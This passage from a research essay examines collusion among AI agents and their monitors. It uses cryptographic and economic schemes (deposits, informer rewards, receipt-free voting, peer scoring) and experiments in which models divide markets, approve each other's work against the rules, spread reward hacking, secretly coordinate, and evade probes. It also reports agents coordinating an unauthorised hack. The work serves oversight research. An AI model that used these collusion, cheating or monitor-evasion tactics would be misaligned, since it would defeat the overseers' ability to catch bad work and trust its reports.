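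Suppose the payment company buys its reviewer from a different developer than its writer, to keep the two separate. Rival developers have a commercial reason to expose each other's faults, much as DKS had a reason to protect farmers from Danisco. But DKS's server carried out a fixed calculation, and people at DKS decided what to do with its share. A model's behaviour depends on its training, and its developer may not know that it favours other models. The rivalry makes a deliberate deal between the developers less likely, but it doesn't make their models less likely to help each other.

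Models from different developers may still share a point of control. If both models run under the payment company's own cloud account, as Multichain's servers reportedly did under one person's, anyone who takes over the account can replace either model or change its instructions. If an engineer gains temporary permission to override the reviewer during a busy week, the company has to revoke it afterwards, which Ronin's operators did not do. And if the reviewer and the human overseer both see a change only through a summary that the writer can edit, the writer can mislead them both, as attackers misled Bybit's signers by altering the transaction details they saw on screen.

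Models are easier to separate physically than people are, since the company can run the writer and the reviewer on different clouds. But separating them does not remove the similarities that come from their training.

A contract can bind the developer of a model but not the model itself. The payment company could require the second developer to announce each new version, keep records of who can change the reviewer, avoid training it on the writer's output, and allow audits, and could claim damages if the developer broke these terms. But the developer may have kept all of them even if the reviewer approves a bad change because of an inclination that nobody intended or knew about. The model has no money or freedom to lose (deposits and rewards designed to change this are a separate matter).

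The difficulty and risk of arranging collusion are the weakest safeguard when the overseers are AI systems. People who conspire have to find each other, and the first to suggest it risks being reported. Two models that already tend towards the same outcome, like those in Potter and colleagues' experiments, can both act to bring it about without either proposing it to the other.

### Outside evaluators

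The closest existing example of institutional separation in AI oversight is between companies and the outside evaluators they have begun to admit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

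METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the October announcement describes. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

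In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on any one's judgement. But METR now works inside both companies, so a blind spot at METR could affect the oversight of both.

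*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. SE Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The October terms partly answer this criticism, because METR can publish without permission and can object to redactions in public. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's commitment, though. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers that a company can't withdraw.

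Evaluators of this kind can't replace a monitor, because six people can't review thousands of agent actions a day. They are better placed to check whether a company's monitors are really separate from its agents. They could find out who can change each model, which accounts the models run under, and whether old permissions are still active. Separation failed in ways like these at Ronin and, by its team's account, at Multichain. Guarding against what happened at Bybit is harder, because METR's researchers see Anthropic largely through Anthropic's own laptops and tools. They would need at least some records from a source Anthropic doesn't control, such as access logs directly from its cloud provider.

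## Making collusion unprofitable

Some protocols don't assume that any party is honest. Their designers assume that each party maximizes its own payoff, and set the payoffs so that a party does better by following the rules than by colluding. Debate is meant to do this with a zero-sum score, but a designer can also use deposits, fines and rewards for informers.

Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, started from a flaw in ordinary secret sharing. Suppose it takes three shares to recover a secret, and each of the three holders wants to learn it but would rather the others did not. They are supposed to announce their shares at the same moment. If two announce and the third stays silent, only the third learns the secret. If either of the others stays silent, a holder gains nothing by announcing. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, which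 *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) compares to a prisoner's dilemma. Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. According to *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), Halpern and Teague showed that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be an equilibrium for such holders.

Their solution keeps the holders from knowing in advance which attempt will reveal the secret. In each attempt, every holder secretly tosses a coin that comes up heads, say, one time in five. The holders learn only whether the number of heads is odd, and if it is, everyone with heads announces their share. A holder with heads then knows that either all three have heads, and the secret will be revealed, or the other two have tails, which is 16 times as likely (0.8² against 0.2²). A holder who keeps quiet gets the secret alone one time in 17. Otherwise the others notice the missing share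 and stop for good. Cheating is worthwhile only if knowing the secret alone is worth more than 17 times as much as sharing it. The drawback is that the holders need 125 attempts on average, because all three coins must come up heads.

### Two clouds and three contracts

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a problem closer to an overseer's. A client pays two cloud providers to run the same computation and accepts the result if their answers match. The clouds could save the cost of the work by agreeing on a made-up answer. The client cannot check the answer, but an arbitrator can redo the computation for more than the two clouds charge together. The contracts are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold the deposits and pay them out automatically.

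Suppose the client pays each cloud w = 10, the computation costs a cloud c = 6, and the arbitrator charges f = 25. Under the client's first contract, each cloud puts down a deposit of d = 40. If the answers differ, the client calls the arbitrator. A cloud that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit. If the other cloud was right, it receives its pay and what is left of the lost deposit after the arbitrator's fee.

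| | Second cloud computes | Second cloud sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud computes | 4 each | first 19, second −40 |
| First cloud sends the agreed wrong answer | first −40, second 19 | 10 each |

Both clouds would earn more by colluding (10) than by computing honestly (4). But a cloud that expects the other to send the wrong answer does better still by computing, as long as

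w − c + d − f > w, which means d > c + f.

Here c + f is 31, so a deposit of 40 is enough. Each cloud then does better by computing whatever the other does.

The clouds can escape this dilemma with a contract of their own. The ringleader offers the other cloud, the follower, a bribe, b = 2, which must be less than the 6 that cheating saves. Each also puts down a second deposit, t = 60, which it loses to the other if it betrays the plan. If both send the wrong answer, the ringleader earns 8 and the follower 12. A follower that betrays the ringleader earns 19 from the client but loses 60, so it ends up with −41. Dong and colleagues require t > z + d − b, where z = w − c + d − f is the 19 that a traitor earns from the client. Here t must exceed 57, which makes the wrong answer the follower's best choice whatever the ringleader does. Once both expect the plan to go ahead, a deposit of just over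 9 is enough, so the colluders can bind each other with much less money than the client needs to separate them.

The client's answer is a third contract, which rewards the first cloud to report the plan:

1. The ringleader signs the colluders' contract.
2. Before signing it too, the follower reports the plan to the client. It puts down 25, which it will lose if the report is false.
3. The follower signs the colluders' contract and sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its second deposit and collects the bribe.
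4. It also gives the client the right answer in secret.
5. The client calls the arbitrator, who finds that both clouds sent a wrong answer. Both lose their first deposits, and the client pays the follower w + 2d − f = 65.

A follower that betrays the ringleader ends up with −40 + 2 + 65 − 6 = 21, compared with 12 for staying loyal, while the ringleader ends up with −42. A ringleader that foresees this never proposes the plan, so both clouds compute honestly and earn 4 each. The forfeited deposits would fund the reward, so the client would pay only 10 in total for a correct answer.

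Competition authorities use the same method. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a cartel of truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

The colluders could respond with yet another contract, although Dong and colleagues argue that this would not help them because, once the arbitrator steps in, each cloud's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. Their argument covers only the client's payments. The arbitrator's ruling is public, so the colluders could agree to destroy both their second deposits if the client ever calls the arbitrator. Reporting would then leave the follower with −39 instead of 21, and the follower would again earn more by staying loyal. The client could offer a larger reward, but the colluders could answer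 with larger deposits.

The proofs also assume that no money comes from outside. If a rival of the client paid each cloud an amount B for getting a wrong answer accepted, the deposit would have to exceed c + f + B, so a bribe of 1,000 would require a deposit of more than 1,031. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit in such cases, which works only if the client has some idea of how large B is.

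### Evidence against the leaker

Private information retrieval lets a user look something up in a database without the servers learning what it was. Suppose two servers hold the same list of bits, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the user wants the third. The user picks some positions at random, say the first and fourth, and asks the first server whether the bits there add up to an odd or an even number. The user then asks the second server the same question about the first, third and fourth positions. The sums are 2 and 3, so the answers are "even" and "odd". Because the answers differ, the third bit must be 1. Each server sees only a random set of positions, but if the servers compare their sets, they can identify the position the user wanted because it is the only difference.

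The usual guarantee assumes a limit on how many servers collude. *Private Information Retrieval from MDS Coded Databases with Colluding Servers* (2017) also covers a version that lists which groups may collude, much like a fail-prone system. In *More Is Merrier* (2024), Gong, Henry and colleagues assume that no server is honest and that each is either self-interested or malicious. They use rewards and penalties paid through a public ledger to deter collusion. If the database is a long list of bits, a server could prove a leak by producing the set of positions that the user had sent to the other server. The approach suits databases with many servers to choose from, where a single query is worth little to any of them.

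This still depends on a conspirator willing to talk. Some forms of secret sharing avoid that because the leak itself produces the evidence. A simple method is to make each share double as the key to its holder's deposit, so anyone who receives the share can take the money. However, the holders could run an MPC protocol on their shares and learn the secret without showing the shares to each other. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024), by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, covers that case too. In its scheme, any unauthorised attempt to recover even part of the secret produces a proof that can cost the cheater a deposit. The scheme assumes that some computations are easy for one machine but impractical to split among several that distrust each other.

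Monitors can approve a bad change without leaking anything to each other, so the change itself may be the only evidence against them.

### Voting without a receipt

Someone who buys votes wants proof that people voted as agreed. In 1994 Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra proposed receipt-free voting, in which voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. A voter can then take the money and vote as they please, so the buyer has little reason to pay. A polling booth prevents such proof as long as nobody photographs their ballot. Estonia's online elections have no booth, but people can vote again and only the last vote counts, so watching someone vote proves little.

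Sealed bids also make collusion harder to sustain in auctions. In an open auction, cartel members see immediately when one of them breaks the agreement, and can punish that member. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others before they find out. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* reports that competition specialists often recommend sealed bids for this reason.

The clouds in Dong and colleagues' scheme do have receipts, because their encrypted answers go onto the blockchain and the colluders' contract compares them with the wrong answer they agreed on. An overseer could avoid giving AI models such receipts by telling the agent only whether an action was approved, not how each monitor voted. An agent that had promised a monitor something for its approval could then rarely be sure that the monitor had voted as agreed. If approval must be unanimous, though, every approved action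 reveals that all the monitors voted for it. Hiding the votes also wouldn't stop a monitor that colludes without wanting anything in return, like the critics that protected their peers unasked.

### What a model could lose

For any of these schemes to work, a party must value something it can lose, believe that the designer will pay and punish as promised, and expect someone to detect cheating. It must also have no larger reward available outside the scheme.

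Money motivates a cloud provider, and the closest equivalent for a model in training is its reward. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer several readings of an AI system's "preferences", including whatever training has reinforced and just a shorthand for consistent choices. Either reading is enough for the mathematics, but neither implies that a model in use will give anything up for a score that no longer affects its training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests other penalties, such as taking away a model's tools or shared memory, or excluding it from a system temporarily or permanently. The paper also notes that a developer could get around a ban on "Model A" by releasing a "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters shifted.

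It may be harder to get a model to believe the promise of a reward. In the cloud scheme, the client locks up the informer's reward in advance, and a program that neither side controls pays it out. A model has no comparable assurance, because the overseer controls what it sees and remembers, and routinely tests models with invented situations. The model may take an offer of a reward for reporting a peer to be another test. It might still report the peer to pass the test, but then the reward would not be its motive, and it may behave differently when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

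Detection in the cloud scheme relies on an arbitrator who can repeat the computation and get the one right answer. An overseer can do that only for a sample of cases, and if it checks one verdict in 50, the penalty must be at least 50 times what the model gains from a bad verdict. An advantage of the scheme is that nobody has to prove a model meant to collude, because it punishes any wrong answer that comes to light, but this means it also punishes honest mistakes. If two models make the same honest mistake, their answers match and the client never calls the arbitrator.

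Leniency for informers is also limited when models merely lean towards the same outcome, because they have no shared plan that one of them could report. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* expects leniency to work particularly well against tacit collusion, because each agent runs the risk that another will report it. This may be true for agents that recognise a common strategy.

The size of a model's outside reward is unknown, as it was for colluding debaters, so the designer has no basis for setting a deposit.

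### Scoring monitors against each other

When nobody can check the answer, an overseer might score each model's report against another model's. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this can bring about any behaviour the models are capable of if the rewards are free to hand out and have no upper limit. Models with different private information must also have different expectations about each other, and whoever designs the scoring must know those expectations.

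Their numerical example fits two monitors that review changes to the payment software. Half of the changes are bad, and in each bad change exactly one of the monitors, either with equal probability, notices the problem. Both would rather approve everything. A monitor that sees no problem should expect the other to see none either two times out of three. A monitor that sees a problem knows that the other has missed it. The overseer scores each report by how well it predicts the other monitor's:

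| | Other monitor reports "fine" | Other monitor reports "problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports "fine" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Monitor reports "problem" | 1 | −1 |

If the other monitor is truthful, a monitor that sees no problem gets an average reward of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 by reporting none, and 1/3 by inventing one. A monitor that sees a problem gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. The reward for telling the truth is therefore 2/9 higher in both cases. A separate adjustment to the reward cancels the monitors' preference for approving.

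Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but both monitors can score higher by changing their reports together. If both always report "fine", each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for truthful monitors, and every bad change goes through. Either monitor could then score 1 by breaking the pact and reporting a problem, so purely self-interested monitors would need a way to bind each other. The clouds used a contract for this, but AI agents that can read each other's code might not need one.

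The basic idea has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained language models with peer scores and recovered most of the accuracy lost to deceptive fine-tuning.

Another of their designs rewards two agents according to the gap between their actions, which can bring both actions very close to what the overseer wants. It requires the agents to have opposite biases and the designer to know how those biases are related, so it doesn't apply to two models that are both biased towards less logging.

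They also study a weak monitor that controls a stronger model, where the right action is a number between 0 and 1 and the overseer's loss is the square of the error. Suppose the stronger model prefers an action 0.3 too high, and the monitor prefers one 0.1 too high. A monitor that can only approve or reject will approve, which gives a loss of 0.09. A monitor that can set the stronger model's rewards will steer it to an action 0.1 too high, which reduces the loss to 0.01. But if the stronger model has no bias, approval causes no loss, while a monitor that sets the rewards still causes a loss of 0.01. Giving the monitor more power therefore helps only if its own bias is small compared with the bias it corrects.

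Bergemann and colleagues find a way to remove even that loss. The monitor chooses from a menu of reward schedules for the stronger model, one for each bias that model might have. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the stronger model will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes far more than the right action. The overseer doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on how large it can be. However, the threat works only if the stronger model pursues the extra reward for taking the extreme action. A model that sided with the monitor could forgo that reward, and the monitor could then safely misreport the model's bias.

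### Rules with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested whether penalties reduce collusion between language models. Two models ran competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms aimed to maximise profit. They could not exchange messages, but they saw the results of the last 30 rounds and kept notes. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other.

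The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, for a total of six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion, out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 50.0% |
| A written ban on collusion in the prompt | 40 | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5 | 5.6% |

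The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings, and pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of identical ones.

The enforcer was an ordinary program that watched the firms' quantities and market shares. After a warning, it fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and it could finally suspend the firm. Firms could work their way back to good standing by competing again. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

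pS ≥ G,

where p is the probability of a penalty, S its size and G the extra profit from collusion. If dividing the market brings in an extra 300 per round and the program penalises it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 600.

The result may overstate how much competition the rules restored. The program checked for market concentration and firm specialisation, the same two measures the experimenters used to score collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs while still limiting competition in other ways. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests real competition, but fines may explain part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

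The experiment was also a favourable case for penalties. The models' task was to make a profit, which a fine directly reduced, and the experimenters could calculate what a competitive market would look like. A monitor that approves a bad change because it favours the outcome is pursuing something other than its score, and there is no formula for the right verdict. Adding fines to the peer-preservation experiments would be a more direct test. The critics' tasks had known answers, so the experimenters could fine every inflated score. The smallest fine that stopped the inflation would be a first estimate of how large a deposit an overseer needs.

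## What experiments show about collusion between models

An overseer can fine models for colluding only if it can recognise collusion, and experimenters measure collusion in different ways. Some look for a plan in what the models write. Others look at what the models do together, such as approving each other's work against the rules. Still others measure how far the result falls short of what the overseer wanted. How serious the same behaviour looks can depend on which measure is used.

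### Broken rules and bad work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two copies of a model that review each other's work, using a test by Shi and colleagues. In each of ten episodes, both agents solve a task and then accept or reject the other's answer. They may accept only if they have received the other's complete work log. But each agent can send only about 1,000 characters, and most logs are at least three times as long, so the rule requires them to reject. Afterwards both agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. Since about 87% of the answers are correct, an agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

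Nobody asked the agents to collude, and in the first episode they followed the rule. By the sixth, every agent running on the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, had accepted at least one answer without the log. In Shi and colleagues' runs of the same model, 98 of 100 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they did so.

| What one counts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
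| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accept wrong work | 10.5% | 0.5% |

Before training, nearly three quarters of the verdicts broke the rule, but only about a tenth accepted a wrong answer. That share was small only because most answers were right. About one in seven accepted answers was wrong, roughly the same proportion as among all answers, so acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right.

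It is doubtful that these agents were colluding. Luo and colleagues also paired an untrained agent with a trained one that rarely accepted without the log. The untrained agent still accepted without it in 69.0% of its verdicts, even though its partner rarely reciprocated. It was probably responding to the feedback, as its partner would have done before training.

The training rewarded each verdict for the evidence behind it, whether or not the verdict turned out to be right. It took 192 interactions and hardly changed how well the agents solved their own tasks. In a version of the test where agents could send the whole log, the model accepted 92% of the time once the log arrived, as it had before training, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Other models needed this training to different degrees. Both agents accepted without the log in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and in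 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Plans that models do not carry out

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure harm on tasks for which a computer can calculate the best joint result. In one of them, six agents divide up the jobs in a software project, and the experimenters give two of the agents a secret channel. A group S of agents colludes if

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ.

Here F is the value of the whole team's result, x* is the best division of the jobs, x_S and x_rest are the choices of the group and of everyone else, and Δ is the smallest loss that counts. If the best division is worth 100 points and the group's choices lower the result to 85, the loss, or regret, is 15.

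To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much each agent could have gained by switching jobs while the others kept theirs. If agents outside the group could have gained 4 points on average and those inside it only 1, the group has an advantage of 3. They also use GPT-4o-mini to score the messages for signs of collusion.

The two methods often gave different results. Agents running either version of Kimi K2 discussed plans to favour each other but gained nothing from them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In a follow-up with one version, the colluding agents could still have taken better jobs when their turn came, but did not. GPT-4.1-mini agents sent messages that looked innocent, but a pair of them increased their advantage by 18.5% over the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini agents made collusive plans and also gained an advantage.

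An overseer who read only the messages would suspect Kimi K2 and clear GPT-4.1-mini. But a gain is not proof of collusion either. Two agents that can talk more will probably coordinate better even if they mean no harm, and a team of honest but clumsy agents would also fall short of the best result. The comparison between models also rests on only ten runs per condition.

In a second task, agents ran hospital departments, and one agent controlled the central supplies. The experimenters told some agents to favour their own group or to sabotage the others. Groups that included the supplier achieved their aims with every model, while groups without it often failed. Unlike a single threshold, a fail-prone system can record this difference.

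### Accepting an unfair advantage

Models can also choose whether to have a secret channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one to agents in two four-player games: Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and Cleanup, in which players pick apples and must keep a river clean so that more grow. An agent could accept a private line to one other player, or secret hints for both of them. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

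Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude had also refused tools that were open to every player, so its earlier refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

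Acceptance rates overstate how many alliances formed. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but only 3% of its offers led to an alliance, because in 97% of cases it chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise its points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four small open models to play the games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what the cards are, and only the next player may challenge the claim. When two players had a private channel, they challenged 30.7% of claims, compared with 97.6% without one, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

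Two debaters with a zero-sum score gain nothing from a promise to collude unless they share some outside benefit. In a game with four players, two can gain at the expense of the other two, even if the scores sum to zero. An overseer who adds debaters and scores them against each other therefore gives some of them a reason to collude.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests whether a warning about monitoring deters collusion. Two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They had no channel, but each could see the other's past prices. The experimenters measured collusion by

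profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Under the basic instruction to maximise profit, each firm earned an average of 27.36 per round. It would have earned 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under a shared monopoly, so the profit gain was 0.44 (5.06 out of a possible 11.45).

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
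| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The same, and your behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The same, and your thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The same, and both will be monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |

Competition would have led to a price of $1.47 and a monopoly to $1.93. The warnings had at most a modest effect, and the intervals are wide enough to include no effect. Agents that ignored the warnings faced no penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about monitoring with consequences. Fines set by another copy of the model also made little difference, unlike the fines that a rule-based program imposed in the market-division experiment.

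The agents told to avoid collusion set prices badly, so they earned less while customers paid nearly the monopoly price. Someone who measured only profits would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the instruction's failure here may be specific to a small model.

Reading the agents' reasoning did not help detect collusion either. The experimenters could move the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78 by altering the model's internal activations. A model that read the written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32–34% across that range, and six other judge models tracked the change no better.

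In most of these experiments, the models received something that made collusion easier or more rewarding: a secret channel, the offer of one, or feedback that punished them for following the rule. The results therefore show how readily models use an opportunity to collude, not how often they would create one. In at least one serious case, agents did create one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Luo and colleagues add that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and were trying to pass tests they could not pass honestly.

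### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) also started with an impossible test, running 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so that every correct solution failed. Vaid told agents not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

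Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The record then made cheating far more common:

| What the agent saw in the team's record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
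| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The first two figures describe teams whose members produced the cheats themselves, and those teams may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problem was to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted records and assigned them to agents. With planted records, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

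The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. A third of the agents that saw these cheats copied them anyway, perhaps because the record contained code that passed the faulty test. An overseer may therefore need to remove rejected work from the record, though Vaid did not test this.

Early warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. When the record included one cheater whose work was not labeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

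Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

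These agents were imitating each other. They made no deal and gained nothing from one another's cheating. This makes no difference to a corruption threshold, which depends only on how many parties break the rule. Suppose five monitors decided by majority, which tolerates two corrupt members (t = 2), and behaved like Vaid's coding agents. If each independently broke the rule 7% of the time, three or more would break it in about 0.3% of cases. If each instead broke it 94% of the time after seeing an accepted violation, three or more would break it in 99.8% of cases. Requiring all five to approve would still fail 73% of the time.

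An overseer who had tested each monitor alone would have used the 7% to choose t. The theorems cover an adversary that chooses during the protocol which parties to corrupt, but they assume that it corrupts at most t of them. When each violation makes the next more likely, nothing keeps the total number of violations below a fixed limit.

Resetting the agents may help, much as cleaning hacked machines helps against an adversary that moves between them. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

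Susceptibility also varies between models, and their ranking is not consistent. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained a small model in a way that led it to cheat, then showed its code to other models. After seeing ten examples from other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its solutions, whereas GPT-5.5 almost never did. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes continued along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. An overseer can't assume that a model that resists one kind of cheat will resist another.

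### Telling colluders from honest groups

A monitor that reads only the conversation can miss hidden messages, so some researchers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Published probes had separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes.

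In their main test, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence supports one option, and some of the agents receive a secret instruction to push the other. They succeeded in 412 of 1,000 attempts. Mohsin and Rahman also included honest groups that resemble colluders:

- agents that coordinate in private for an honest purpose
- agents that receive the instruction to collude but refuse
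- agents that openly prefer the option the colluders would push
- groups under open pressure to choose that option because of its cost.

A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a colluding case above an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A rule that only checks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it, when an overseer could still act. The scores of two language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

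Earlier tests had also compared uninstructed agents with agents told to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. One published method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from agents that had refused. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of another method flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input.

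Comparisons with text monitors were also misleading. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote, so no one reading the discussion could have seen whom they favoured. Mohsin and Rahman's best text monitor of public positions caught 5% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest groups. Their best probe caught 86%, but largely because it could detect an instruction that did not appear in the public discussion.

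To find out whether a probe can detect the decision itself, the researchers gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices caught 45% of attempts, again with false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, about one alarm in 23 would be genuine.

Probes did better when Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into some agents instead of instructing them. The instruction-based probe separated these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995, although it also flagged more than a fifth of the honest groups at its original alarm setting. But the same probe did no better than guessing on Shi and colleagues' recordings of agents that had drifted into approving each other's work. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 on those recordings, because the agents had openly discussed what they were doing.

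## Would more capable systems collude anyway?

Experiments on current models cannot show how more capable ones would behave. More capable models may be better at recognising a shared interest and acting on it undetected. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion even among superhuman systems. His critics expect such systems to find a way to cooperate whatever the designers do. Drexler's argument is older than language models. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990.

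### The argument that collusion is fragile

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) restates an argument he first made in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument concerns systems that answer questions at a superhuman level, any of which might lie to further its own aims.

1. Whether collusion succeeds depends on the conditions the systems work under.
2. Designers can choose conditions that make collusion fragile.
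3. They have practical reasons to choose those conditions anyway.
4. A capable system in such an arrangement would recognise that lying is risky.
5. Several systems that nobody trusts can therefore give answers that people can trust.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Practical reason for the hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | More proposals to choose from |
| Collusion survives a few defectors | One defector ruins it | Any critic can expose a bad answer |
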